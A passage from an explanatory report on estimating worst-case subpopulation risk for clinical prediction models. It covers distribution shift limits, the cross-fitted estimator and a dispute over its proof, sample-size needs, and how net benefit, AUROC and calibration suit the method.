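They then showed how developers and clinicians might narrow the shifts in three rounds. With no limits on δ, the worst case was the same impossible hospital, and accuracy fell to 16%. In the second round, they limited how far testing of sick patients could change relative to testing of healthy ones. Worst-case accuracy rose to 50%, but the worst case was now a hospital that tests nobody. In the third, they applied the same δ to everyone and let the overall testing rate fall from 50% to no lower than 30%, which raised worst-case accuracy to 69%.

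The model was the same in all three rounds, so the rise from 16% to 69% came entirely from judgements about which hospitals are realistic. These judgements seem reasonable here, but a developer could keep tightening the limits until the result looked good. Thams and colleagues warn that a worst-case figure can create false confidence if the chosen shifts leave out important real changes. For example, a single δ for all patients would miss a hospital that tests fewer elderly patients but more young ones. The subpopulation approach would include that hospital even if nobody had thought of it, provided age and testing were among the variables. Thams and colleagues call the two approaches complementary. A sensible order is to calculate the worst-case subpopulation first, look at the practice it implies, and add limits on δ only if clinicians can explain why that practice couldn't occur.

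### Other ways to limit a shift

The share α limits how much more common any kind of patient can become, to at most 1/α times its share of the evaluation data. Subbaswamy and colleagues show that this is equivalent to a divergence ball, a set of distributions within a stated distance of the evaluation data. The distance is the logarithm of the largest such increase, so the radius is log(1/α). Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, averages the log of the increase over the new population. Suppose dialysis patients grow from 1% to 10% of one hospital's patients, while another hospital that was half women becomes a women's hospital. Covering the dialysis change requires an α of 10% or less, while covering the other requires 50% or less, so the dialysis change is the larger one by this measure. It is the smaller one by Kullback–Leibler divergence, with a distance of 0.14 compared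 with 0.69. Neither measure is correct in general, but α is easier to explain to a hospital and protects better against rapid growth in a small group.

All of these methods only reweight patients already in the data. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far data values have to move to turn one distribution into another, also allows for values that never appeared. *Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) combines both kinds of change by assigning one penalty to moving a patient's data and another to changing a patient's weight. It then looks for the change with the smallest total penalty that pushes the loss past a threshold. Making either penalty infinite rules out that kind of change. If reweighting is ruled out, only the recorded values can change, which could represent a lactate analyser that reads slightly high. However,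 the user has to decide how many years of age are equivalent to a given change in lactate, which is at least as hard as choosing α.

Knowing the direction of a change can make the worst case much less pessimistic. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) studies training when the direction is known but the size isn't, and finds that the worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball can be far from any distribution in the known direction. A hospital that plans to order fewer tests has little reason to prepare for every other change of the same size.

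Real differences between sites may also be closer to random than adversarial. In *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*, Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2024) model them as the sum of many small, random changes that affect every part of the data. In this model, the relation between patients' characteristics and outcomes also shifts, and it shifts more for rarer kinds of patient. In *Beyond Reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024) tested the idea on 680 social-science studies that repeated 25 experiments across 65 sites. Adjusting for participants' characteristics did not explain the differences between sites, but the unexplained part was usually no larger than the observed difference in characteristics when both were put on a standard scale. Worst-case intervals covered the true results but were too wide to be very useful.

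Those sites were all trying to run the same experiment, and Jin and colleagues caution that the random model may not apply when recruitment differs systematically. For example, a children's hospital and a cancer centre take different patients by design. The random model might suit hospitals in one network that share protocols, but these studies did not test it on clinical prediction models.

### What no choice of variables covers

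Reweighting can't add patients who are missing from the evaluation data, and holding variables fixed makes this limit stricter. Studying a change in test ordering with age held fixed requires data on both tested and untested patients of each age. If doctors never order lactate for patients under 30 without a fever, we can't use the data to estimate how the model would perform if they did. *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2025) similarly points out that if some kinds of patients appear in only one of two populations, the usual measure of how the relation between characteristics and outcome has changed isn't well defined.

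Patients can also be missing because nobody measured their outcome. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) tests a fixed model, trained at one intensive care hospital, at three others where clinicians had measured the outcomes only in selected patients. Methods that ignored the difference between hospitals underestimated the error for BNP, a blood marker of heart strain, at two of the three hospitals, and for low blood oxygen at one. Correcting for the selection of patients changed some estimates further. The missing outcomes remain unknown, so these comparisons are between statistical estimates, but they suggest that evaluating a model only on tested patients can be misleading.

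The worst-case estimate is harder to apply when the relation between patients' characteristics and the model's error changes. Suppose a hospital replaces its lactate analyser with one that reads 20% higher. Patients are as ill as before and doctors order the test just as often, but the model receives larger numbers and may raise more false alerts. The estimate still uses error rates measured with the old analyser. A new outcome definition causes the same problem. When Michigan's researchers defined sepsis differently from Epic, they changed which predictions counted as errors, which a change in the mix of patients could not have done.

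The user could try to cover such changes by letting every feature and the outcome shift together, but the worst-case subpopulation could then again be just the patients the model got wrong. The estimate also still couldn't include lactate values that never occurred in the data.

Without outcomes, data on the new hospital's patients may not reveal a change in how their features relate to the outcome. *Available Guardrails* (2026), which studies models that can decline to answer, finds that reweighting by inputs, such as patients' features, doesn't correct for a change in that relation alone. In its non-clinical experiments, 2,000 checks detected a 2.5% change of this kind only 11.3% of the time. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a way to test which subgroups have been affected by a change in patient mix and which by a change in outcomes. One of its cases is a hospital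 readmission model moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital. Testing for a change in outcomes requires outcomes from the new hospital, which a developer won't have before the model is tried there.

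## How is the worst case estimated, and how precise is it?

The worked examples so far began with a known error rate for each kind of patient. In real evaluation data, each patient has one prediction and one outcome, and therefore one loss. The conditional risk μ is the average loss over many patients with the same characteristics W, which we can't observe directly. If W is a group letter and each group has hundreds of patients, the group's average loss is a good estimate of μ. But if W combines age, sex, ward and kidney function, most combinations occur once or not at all, and we have to estimate μ with a regression that uses data from similar patients.

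*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) notes that the tail in worst-case subpopulation risk consists of expected losses, which a developer has to estimate first. Finance mostly avoids this problem, because a bank observes the losses whose worst tail it wants to average.

### The procedure

Subbaswamy and colleagues estimate the worst case as follows.

1. Split the evaluation patients at random into folds. (They used ten for their sepsis model.)
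2. Set one fold aside. On the others, fit a regression that predicts each patient's loss from W and, where used, Z. Its predictions, μ̂, are the estimates of conditional risk.
3. On the same folds, find the cut-off η̂ that a fraction α of the predictions exceed. If Z is in use, a quantile regression gives a separate cut-off for each value of Z.
4. In the fold set aside, select the patients whose predicted loss is at or above the cut-off.
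5. Calculate the tail average of the predicted losses, using the dual formula.
6. Compare the selected patients' observed losses with their predicted losses, and add the difference as a correction.
7. Repeat with each fold set aside in turn, and average the results.

In symbols, with h = 1 for a selected patient and 0 for everyone else, the estimate is the average over patients of

η̂ + (μ̂ − η̂)₊ / α + h × (loss − μ̂) / α

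Suppose the fold set aside has 1,000 patients, α is 20% and the cut-off is 8%. The procedure selects 200 patients, and the regression predicts an average error of 15% for them, which is the estimate from step 5. The sepsis model actually got 34 of the 200 wrong, or 17%, so the correction adds two percentage points.

The confidence interval is calculated from the spread of the individual terms in that average. In this example, a patient who isn't selected contributes 0.08, a selected patient the model got right contributes −0.32, and a selected patient it got wrong contributes 4.68. The standard error is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by the square root of the number of patients, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the average.

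Li and colleagues use nearly the same procedure. They select patients using the cut-off from the other folds, but they search for the best cut-off again in the held-out fold to compute the tail average in step 5.

When the variables are yes-or-no, many patients share the same predicted loss, and the cut-off can land on all of them at once. Subbaswamy and colleagues break these ties by adding a tiny random number to each prediction. In the example with groups A to E, this would select a random third of group C instead of all of it. If the random numbers lie between 0 and ε, the worst-case risk changes by at most ε. They used ε = 0.00001.

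### Why the correction is needed

Without step 6, the result is a plug-in estimate, which treats the regression's predictions as the true conditional risks. The estimate can be too high or too low.

If a model's true error rate is 10% in each of 100 patient groups, its worst-case error is also 10%, whatever share of patients the worst case covers. But if a developer has only 50 patients from each group, the observed rates will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 4 points, and the 20 groups with the highest rates will average about 16%. A plug-in estimate based on these rates would be about six points too high. New patients from the same 20 groups will have an error rate of about 10%, so using them to correct the estimate removes the excess. The correction works because these patients were not used to choose the groups. Splitting the data into folds keeps the two sets of patients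 separate, a technique statisticians call cross-fitting.

Most regressions also smooth their predictions to avoid fitting noise, which pulls high predicted losses towards the average and makes a plug-in estimate too low. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) warns that similar estimates of how a policy affects the worst-off can be sensitive to errors in the fitted outcomes, so it adds a correction. Li and colleagues used a plug-in estimate in an earlier conference version of their paper, then developed the corrected one.

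An estimate is debiased if small errors in its fitted parts have almost no effect on it. Both papers prove that their debiased estimates approach the true worst case at a rate of n^(−1/2), where n is the number of patients, so halving the error takes four times as many patients. The proofs assume that the largest error in μ̂, over all kinds of patient, shrinks faster than n^(−1/3), and the same for the cut-off. At exactly that rate, halving the error in μ̂ would take eight times as many patients. The error in the final estimate can shrink faster than the errors in its fitted parts because debiasing leaves only the square of those errors, and the square of n^(−1/3) is n^(−2/3), which shrinks faster than n^(−1/2).

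A developer can't check these rates on one dataset. Subbaswamy and colleagues explain that if the regression never converges to the true μ, the estimate won't converge to the true worst case. If the regression converges too slowly, the estimate may still converge, but its confidence interval may be wrong. *Treatment Effect Risk* (Kallus, 2022) requires only a rate of n^(−1/4) for a similar estimator, which measures how a policy change affects the people it harms most. One sufficient condition for this rate is that the function being fitted has more than d/2 derivatives, where d is the number of variables. With ten continuous variables, that means more than five derivatives, and clinicians have no reason to expect a model's errors to vary that smoothly with age or kidney function.

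Li and colleagues also prove bounds that hold for a finite number of patients, including one designed for complex regressions such as deep networks, but these bounds contain an unspecified constant. With 10,000 patients, ten folds and a share of 20%, the sampling term in the deep-network bound is about 290 percentage points times that constant at 85% confidence. Unless the constant is below about a third, the bound doesn't rule out any error rate. The bounds show that the method improves with more data, but they don't give a hospital a usable margin of error.

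### The dispute over the 2021 estimator

Li and colleagues say that the estimator of Subbaswamy and colleagues does not appear to be debiased and that the proof of its main theorem is wrong. Their objection concerns the cut-off, which Subbaswamy and colleagues fit separately and plug in. The estimate therefore has to be insensitive to errors in the cut-off as well as to errors in μ. Li and colleagues think the 2021 proof fails to establish this property, called Neyman orthogonality. If they are right, the published confidence intervals could be centred on the wrong value.

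The following check was made here and comes from neither paper. For a selected patient, the tail average contributes μ − η and the correction contributes loss − μ, so μ cancels. With no fixed variables, the whole expression reduces to

η + 1{μ ≥ η} × (loss − η) / α

where 1{μ ≥ η} is 1 for selected patients and 0 for the rest. At the true μ, the slope of its average with respect to η is

1 − P(μ ≥ η) / α

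At the true cut-off, a fraction α of patients have μ above η, so the slope with respect to η is zero and a small error in the cut-off has almost no effect on the estimate. A small error in μ only changes whether the procedure selects patients whose μ is very close to η. Their losses average about η, so loss − η averages about zero, and adding or dropping them hardly changes the estimate. With fixed variables, the same argument applies at each value of Z.

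In the earlier fold of 1,000 patients, suppose the cut-off is slightly too low, so the procedure selects 220 patients instead of 200. The extra 20 have an error rate of about 8%, which lowers the average among those selected from 17% to 16.2%. The formula gives 8 + (220/200) × (16.2 − 8), which is still 17%.

The orthogonality condition appears to hold, although its proof takes a shortcut. The proof moves the selection indicator h in a straight line from its true value to its fitted one, but h can only be 0 or 1. The conclusion still holds because the affected term averages to zero at the true μ. Li and colleagues also object that the proof cites Danskin's theorem, which concerns the derivative of a maximum, for a formula that involves no optimization. But (x)₊ is the maximum of x and zero, so the citation may be defensible.

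Work on other problems reaches similar conclusions. Kallus fits the cut-off separately in an estimator of the same form and proves that errors in the cut-off have no first-order effect on the estimate. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* notes that one can build a debiased estimator with the cut-off plugged in.

The check does require that no large group of patients sits exactly at the cut-off. With groups A to E at α = 20%, group C does, which is why moving the cut-off from 8% to 15% raised the earlier result from 17% to 18.75%. The random numbers that break ties remove this problem in theory. In practice they were at most 0.00001 in the sepsis experiment, and the error in a cut-off fitted to 10,000 patients is probably much larger. For a shifting variable such as whether doctors ordered a test, the theorem may therefore be a poor guide at that sample size. (Li and colleagues' theorem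 also excludes such groups.)

If both methods use the same fitted parts, Li and colleagues' estimate is never higher than the 2021 one, because it uses the cut-off that makes the tail average as low as possible. Away from such groups, the gap shrinks with the square of the error in the cut-off. The choice of W and the number of patients probably matter more than which of the two methods a developer uses.

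### How many patients a small share needs

The table gives approximate 95% intervals for the error rates of groups A to E, using the variance formula above. The calculation assumes that the regression has ranked the groups correctly, so intervals in practice would be less trustworthy.

| Share α | Worst-case error | Interval with 10,000 patients | Interval with 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.2% | 5.7–6.7% | 5–8% |
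| 20% | 17% | 15–19% | 12–22% |
| 10% | 22.5% | 20–25% | 14–31% |
| 5% | 30% | 26–34% | 17–43% |

When the share α is 5%, each selected patient's loss counts 20 times, so a few extra mistakes change the estimate a lot. Subbaswamy and colleagues note that the variance estimate scales with 1/α², but its actual growth is usually closer to 1/α because only a fraction α of patients contribute the inflated terms. No estimation method can avoid this growth in general. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026), written about software agents, proves that estimating a tail average to a given precision can take 1/α times as many observations as estimating an ordinary average, or 20 times as many at 5%.

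A larger clinical dataset shows the same widening. Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, applied the 2021 method to a model that predicts deterioration in hospital patients, using 60,998 encounters from five hospitals. They computed the intervals by bootstrap instead of from the disputed theorem. The AUROC interval was 0.985 to 0.987 over all patients and 0.910 to 0.929 in the worst 5%, nearly ten times as wide.

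The estimate is much less precise when the disease is rare. The sepsis evaluation by Subbaswamy and colleagues in 2021 used 10,000 patients, of whom about 2.1% had sepsis. If sepsis is one of the fixed variables, the worst 5% contains 500 patients and only about 10 cases. If the model detects 7 of those 10, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 35% to 93%, so the hospital can't tell whether the model misses most cases or very few.

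Estimating a sensitivity of 70% to within 10 points would require about 80 cases in the worst 5%, and so an evaluation set of roughly 77,000 patients. Subbaswamy and colleagues had 278,947 encounters but used most of them to train their models. A buyer testing a finished model could use every eligible patient for evaluation.

*Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* says that studies may need enough patients to reach a chosen precision in each subgroup, or may simply report subgroup results with confidence intervals. A wide interval shows the uncertainty but doesn't settle whether the model is safe for that subgroup.

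Uncertainty also affects the robustness threshold α*. With a tolerance of 14%, the sepsis model's true α* is 30%. A cautious developer would instead use the share at which the upper end of the interval falls to 14%. That share is about 34% with 10,000 patients and 43% with 1,000, so a small evaluation set makes the same model look less robust. Li and colleagues estimate α* from the plug-in curve, without the correction, so bias in the regression can also bias the threshold.

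If the upper limit is too imprecise to use, *READY or Not* (2026), which sets out tests for AI agents in businesses, says the right result is "insufficient evidence". The same rule would suit a hospital, which might otherwise be tempted to relax the tolerance until the model passes.

### How a small bad group can disappear

A confidence interval is reliable only if the procedure has selected roughly the right patients. If smoothing has hidden a small group, the interval can be narrow and far too low.

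Suppose 10,000 patients include 200 for whom the sepsis model errs 40% of the time, while it errs on 5% of everyone else. The regression can't separate these 200 from 800 similar patients, so it predicts the average error rate, 12%, for all 1,000. At α = 2%, the true worst case is the 200 patients with a 40% error rate. But because all 1,000 have the same predicted loss, the procedure selects 200 of them roughly at random. About 40 come from the high-error group, and the error rate among those selected is about 12%.

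The correction leaves the estimate unchanged, because observed and predicted losses among the selected patients both average 12%. At α = 10% the estimate would be correct, because the true worst case would then be the bad group plus 800 others, who together also have an average error of 12%. Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that the method can underestimate the worst case in this way when α is small, the regression smooths heavily and the dataset isn't large enough.

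Kallus proves a general version. If the fitted function is wrong, the corrected estimate makes the worst-affected people look better off than they are, apart from random error. For a clinical model, the estimated worst-case risk is then too low. This happens because the procedure still selects a subpopulation of share α and measures its average loss, which cannot exceed that of the worst subpopulation of the same size.

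Kallus regards this as a strength, because an estimate that shows harm remains valid even when the regression is crude. In an analysis of a hypothetical change to French job counselling, the average effect was a 1.22-point rise in re-employment. A plain linear regression still found, at 90% confidence, a subpopulation of about 56% whom the change would harm on average. With only four characteristics in the regression, the analysis found no significant harm.

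If the estimated worst-case risk is clearly above the tolerance, the model has a problem, and a better regression would probably raise the estimate further. If the estimate is below the tolerance, the model may be safe, or the regression may have missed patients for whom the model performs poorly. Trying several regressions would help, and an estimate that rises sharply with a more flexible regression is a warning that the simpler one may have missed such patients. Choosing the highest estimate afterwards would bring back the bias that the folds were meant to remove, so the final estimate should come from patients whose data were not used to choose the regression.

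A very flexible regression has its own problem when the subpopulation is a small share of patients, because a handful of patients with high losses may be a real group or just bad luck. Subbaswamy and colleagues list this as a limitation of their 2024 study. The smallest subgroup they reported had 306 patients, and many hospitals would have far fewer in a comparable group.

### When patients are not independent

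Both theorems assume that patients are independent draws from one population, but hospital data often violate this. In the Michigan validation of Epic's model, for example, some people had more than one stay. If one person's stays fall in different folds, the regression may have been fitted to data from the same patient who is supposed to supply an independent correction. Keeping all of a person's stays in the same fold prevents this.

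Patients within a hospital also resemble one another because they share its doctors, laboratory and testing habits. Survey statisticians usually allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients from each hospital and ρ is the correlation between losses in the same hospital. For example, if ρ is 0.01 and the worst-case subpopulation has 50 patients from each of ten hospitals, the variance rises by about half, and the 500 patients give about as much precision as 340 independent ones. If all 500 come from one hospital, they give about as much precision as 80 independent patients, and the interval should be about 2.4 times as wide as it would be if all 500 were independent.

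Selecting the worst patients can easily produce this concentration. If the model does badly at one hospital, that hospital's patients will tend to have the highest predicted losses and make up most of the worst-case subpopulation. The estimated worst-case risk may then mostly reflect the model's performance at that hospital, even though it appears to describe a type of patient.

A developer with data from many hospitals can get a more realistic interval by resampling whole hospitals instead of individual patients. With four or five hospitals, this gives only a rough estimate of the uncertainty. With one hospital, it is impossible, and an interval from resampling patients can be narrow but not apply anywhere else, as happened with the original Epic model.

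### Synthetic patients

When a group has too few real patients, a developer could generate artificial ones. In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) train a generative model on the real test data, use it to generate many new records for a small group, and test the prediction model on those. The generator is meant to learn how characteristics and outcomes are related across the whole dataset, then apply those relations to the small group.

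One test of synthetic data used five medical and financial datasets and compared each estimate of model performance with performance on a much larger set of real data. For groups defined by two characteristics, such as young women, the average error was 11.9 with synthetic data and 20.3 with the real test data alone. In another test, models were moved from American to British cancer patients, and the synthetic data generator was given some information about the British patients' characteristics. The synthetic estimates were off by 0.023 on average, compared with 0.258 for the American test data.

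These are large improvements, but the generator learns only from the patients in the test set. If it learns from ten septic patients and produces 10,000, an interval calculated from the 10,000 will be very narrow, even though the evidence still comes from those ten and whatever the generator learned from the other patients. Van Breugel and colleagues instead train several generators and use the variation between them to measure uncertainty. Over 20 random splits of the data, intervals from five or ten generators contained the true performance more often than bootstrap intervals did. But all the generators learn from the same patients, so they can all be wrong in the same way.

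Van Breugel and colleagues acknowledge that their synthetic-data method may fail when there are only a handful of real examples, which is when a hospital would most want to use it. The method also depends on the user's assumptions about how the new population differs. They tested it on groups they had named in advance. A search for the worst subpopulation in synthetic data might instead find the patients whom the generator represents worst, or miss a group on which the model performs badly because the generator has smoothed out that group's differences. A hospital can use synthetic results to help choose which patients to collect more data on, but it needs real data from those patients to decide whether the model is safe.

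## Which kind of error should be measured?

The worst case depends on the loss, which the user has to choose. Most of the examples so far counted the model's mistakes. Subbaswamy and colleagues did the same with their sepsis model and reported accuracy, the share of patients for whom the model is right. Accuracy is easy to explain, but when a disease is rare it can make a useless model look better than a useful one. Only 2.1% of their patients had sepsis, so a model that never raised an alert would have been 97.9% accurate.

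Accuracy counts a missed case and a false alert as equally bad. Suppose doctors want an alert whenever a patient's risk of sepsis is at least 10%, and a model estimates every patient's risk correctly. It raises no alert for patients at 9% risk, which is an error for the 9% of them who get sepsis. It raises an alert for patients at 11% risk, which accuracy counts as an error for the 89% who don't. A search for the patients with the lowest accuracy would therefore select the 11% group before the 9% group, although the model did what the doctors wanted for both.

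Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, call a measure improper if a model with the correct probabilities can score worse on average than one with incorrect probabilities. Accuracy is improper at any threshold except 50%. They tested an ovarian cancer model on 894 women and found that it underestimated risk. Correcting its predictions improved every measure that reaches its best value only with the correct probabilities, but reduced accuracy at a 10% threshold.

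### Net benefit

Net benefit gives the two kinds of error different weights:

net benefit = true alerts / n − (false alerts / n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients and t is the risk threshold, the lowest risk at which clinicians would want to act. At a threshold of 10%, t / (1 − t) is 1/9, so nine false alerts cancel out one true alert. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, compare net benefit to a trader's profit, with true positives as income, false positives as spending, and the threshold as the exchange rate.

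Suppose 21 of every 1,000 patients have sepsis. Across the evaluation data, a model produces 14 true alerts and 90 false ones per 1,000 patients, so its net benefit is 0.014 − 0.090/9 = 0.004. In a worst-case subpopulation with the same share of sepsis, it produces 10 true alerts and 120 false ones per 1,000, so its net benefit is 0.010 − 0.120/9 = −0.0033.

| Per 1,000 patients | True alerts | False alerts | Accuracy | Net benefit |
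|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 0 | 0 | 97.9% | 0 |
| Model, all patients | 14 | 90 | 90.3% | 0.004 |
| Model, worst-case subpopulation | 10 | 120 | 86.9% | −0.0033 |
| Alert for everyone | 21 | 979 | 2.1% | −0.088 |

The model's accuracy is slightly lower in the subpopulation than overall, and in both it is lower than the accuracy of never raising an alert. The alerts have a positive net benefit overall but do more harm than good in the subpopulation, where their net benefit is negative. A net benefit of 0.004 is equivalent to finding four cases per 1,000 patients with no false alerts. The highest possible value here is 0.021, for a model that finds all 21 cases with no false alerts.

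Net benefit is positive exactly when the positive predictive value is above the threshold. In the example, 13% of alerts are correct across all patients, but only 8% are correct in the subpopulation.

A net benefit of zero is the result when nobody acts, which is a weak standard for a hospital where doctors already look for sepsis. In the Michigan validation, Epic's original model produced 843 true alerts and 6,128 false ones. If nine false alerts do as much harm as one true alert does good, the model's net benefit was 0.004. It falls to −0.013 if only the 183 true alerts for patients who did not receive timely antibiotics count as gains.

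### Finding the worst net benefit

To calculate worst-case subpopulation risk, a developer needs a score for each patient, which can come from net benefit. A patient with a true alert scores 1, a patient with a false alert scores −1/9, and everyone else scores 0. Net benefit is the average of these scores, so the developer can reverse their signs and use them as losses in the same procedure as before.

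However, a missed case scores 0, the same as a healthy patient with no alert. Consider two groups of 1,000 patients. In the first, 60 have sepsis, and the model finds 10 of them and raises 45 false alerts. In the second, two have sepsis, and the model finds both and raises 90 false alerts. The net benefit is 0.005 in the first group and −0.008 in the second, so the adversary picks the second, even though the model misses 50 cases in the first.

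To find missed cases, the developer can give each missed case a loss of 1 and each false alert a loss of 1/9. The average loss, or weighted error, is 0.055 in the first group and 0.010 in the second. It equals the share of patients with the disease minus the net benefit, so the two measures rank models identically on the same patients. They can rank groups of patients differently because some groups have more disease. Alerts do the most harm compared with no alerts in the group with the lowest net benefit, while the model's mistakes cause the greatest average loss in the group with the highest weighted error. If disease status is a fixed variable, every subpopulation has the same share of disease, and searching by either measure selects the same patients.

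Both measures are imprecise when there are few cases. For the 1,000 patients above, a net benefit of 0.004 has a 95% interval of about −0.004 to 0.012, so the hospital couldn't tell whether the alerts help. Vickers and colleagues argue that someone who must choose now should take the option with the highest expected benefit, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. They accept that intervals can help show whether more research is needed, which a hospital often wants to know before deploying a model.

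### Who sets the threshold

The people who act on the alerts and the patients affected should set the threshold. Van Calster and colleagues say that it should rest on medical arguments, not on whichever value maximizes a statistical measure. They also expect people to disagree about the threshold. For the ovarian cancer model, which is used to help decide how extensive surgery should be, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%.

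A more effective drug lowers the risk threshold for treatment. Vickers and colleagues describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. Its benefit equals its harm for a patient whose risk of a heart attack is 10%. If the drug cut that risk by a fifth, benefit and harm would be equal at a risk of 5%.

The threshold can decide whether a model passes. With the same alerts but a 5% threshold, 19 false alerts offset one true alert, and the net benefit in the worst-case subpopulation above rises from −0.0033 to 0.0037. A developer free to choose the threshold could therefore turn a failure into a pass. It would be safer for clinicians to agree on a range of thresholds before anyone sees the results, and for the developer to report the worst case at both ends.

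*Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) shows how much the choice of error measure matters in practice. It followed models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals. At one hospital, the share of patients with a sepsis alert rose from 11.9% in 2018 to 17.2% in 2021, although sepsis had not become more common. The AUROC hardly changed, but the calibration of the sepsis model shifted. The study found no significant change in net benefit at the thresholds considered relevant.

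The researchers had chosen that hospital's sepsis alert threshold, 2.67%, to balance the rates of false positives and false negatives. At that threshold, one true alert is worth about 36 false ones, so the 53 extra alerts per 1,000 patients are as bad as losing 1.5 true alerts. At a 10% threshold, they would be as bad as losing six, in a population with only about 17 cases per 1,000. Staff who had to answer the extra alerts might disagree that the model's usefulness was unchanged.

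### Why AUROC does not fit

AUROC is calculated from pairs of patients, so a single patient has no AUROC, and there is no average loss to estimate for each kind of patient. A developer could score each septic patient by the share of healthy patients ranked below them, but that score would change whenever the adversary added or removed a healthy patient.

AUROC also changes with the patient mix, even if every predicted risk is correct. If a model gives exactly the right risk to 900 patients with a 1% risk of sepsis and 100 with a 30% risk, its AUROC over all 1,000 is 0.85. Squared error is higher in the 30% group, so the worst-case subpopulation at α = 10% is those 100 patients. They all have the same predicted risk, so the AUROC among them is 0.5, no better than chance, even though the model made no avoidable error.

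Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2020), in *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve*, give a less extreme case. Their simulated model uses one patient characteristic and has an AUROC of 0.740 in the population it was built on. In a population where that characteristic varies half as much, the AUROC falls to 0.641, although the predictions are still correct. The AUROC also falls to 0.641 if the characteristic varies as much as before but has half the effect, and in that case the predictions are wrong. The AUROC alone therefore doesn't show whether the predictions are still correct in a new population.

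The two causes can also hide each other. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* examined a test that compares AUROCs to decide whether two populations are alike. The test detected a difference when only the patient mix had changed, but none when the model's predictors had become weaker and the patients more varied.

Sadatsafavi and colleagues separate the causes by calculating the AUROC that the model should have in the new patients if its predicted risks are right. In their example, this expected AUROC falls to 0.641 when patients are more alike, matching the observed value, but stays at 0.740 when the characteristic loses half its effect. A gap between expected and observed AUROC therefore points to wrong predictions. (The reverse doesn't hold, because predictions that are all too high or all too low may leave almost no gap. The average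 predicted risk also has to match the share of patients who fall ill.)

Some developers select patients by average loss and then report the model's AUROC on them, as in the deterioration study by Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues. This AUROC describes the selected patients, but it isn't a worst case, because another subpopulation of the same size may have a lower one. It also doesn't have to fall steadily as α shrinks. The formula for the confidence interval no longer applies, although a bootstrap can still give an interval for the selected patients.

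Selecting the subpopulation with the highest loss can miss the patients whom a model ranks least accurately. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested a model that predicts death in hospital, using records from Stanford. With few exceptions, groups with higher death rates had higher average loss, and a group's average loss was almost unrelated to its AUROC or calibration.

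| Age | Died in hospital | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 0.7% | 0.73 |
| 30–44 | 0.6% | 0.89 |
| 45–54 | 1.8% | 0.82 |
| 55–64 | 2.5% | 0.82 |
| 65–74 | 2.9% | 0.79 |
| 75–89 | 4.1% | 0.73 |

A search by loss would probably start with the oldest patients and reach the youngest near the end, yet the model ranks patients equally badly within both groups. The young patients' predicted risks were also off by 0.63 percentage points on average, which is nearly as large as their death rate but too small to affect the loss much.

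Pfohl and colleagues point out that a group's AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients within that group. A model could therefore have a good AUROC among both older and younger patients while assigning higher risk to healthy older patients than to sick younger ones.

### Calibration

Calibration is also a property of groups, since nobody can tell from one patient whether a 20% risk was right. But the simplest kind of calibration fits the worst-case method. It requires the average predicted risk to match the share of patients who fall ill. The developer scores each patient as the outcome (1 if the patient falls ill, 0 if not) minus the predicted risk, then averages the scores. If 100 patients have a predicted risk of 20% and 40 of them develop sepsis, those 40 score 0.8 each and the other 60 score −0.2. The average is 0.2, so the model underestimated their risk by 20 percentage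 points.

With this score as the loss, the adversary finds the subpopulation whose risk the model underestimates most. If the sign is reversed, it finds the subpopulation whose risk is most overestimated. Errors in opposite directions cancel out among patients who share the same W, so a developer should also draw a calibration plot for the selected patients. If W contains every characteristic the model uses, the search tests what Van Calster and colleagues call strong calibration, which means that the predicted risk is correct for every combination of characteristics. They consider this unachievable in practice, so a developer should expect some error and measure how large it is.

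Selecting patients by loss and then checking their calibration may miss the patients with the worst calibration, like the youngest group at Stanford, but it avoids a weakness of AUROC. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when only the mix of patient characteristics changes, while its AUROC usually changes. So if the adversary selects patients only by characteristics the model uses, poor calibration among them reflects wrong predictions or chance.

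The pattern reverses if the shifting variable is the disease itself. Suppose sepsis becomes twice as common, rising from 2% to 4% of patients, and septic patients look the same as before. The AUROC doesn't change, but about 18% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% now have sepsis. Van Amsterdam expects stable AUROC for many diagnostic models, which infer a disease from its symptoms, and stable calibration for many models that predict future events. In validation studies of heart disease models, AUROC did vary more for prediction than for diagnosis, but the studies included only 11 diagnostic models. A sepsis model often uses both causes, such as age, and effects, such as fever, so neither AUROC nor calibration is sure to stay stable.

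### Patients who are hard to predict

Some losses are high because nobody could have predicted the outcome. If a group's true risk is p and the model predicts p̂, the average squared error, known as the Brier score, is

p(1 − p) + (p − p̂)²

The first part is the irreducible uncertainty, which remains even if the prediction is exact. The second part is the model's own error.

| True risk | Predicted risk | Irreducible part | Model's error | Brier score |
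|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2% | 2% | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| 2% | 22% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

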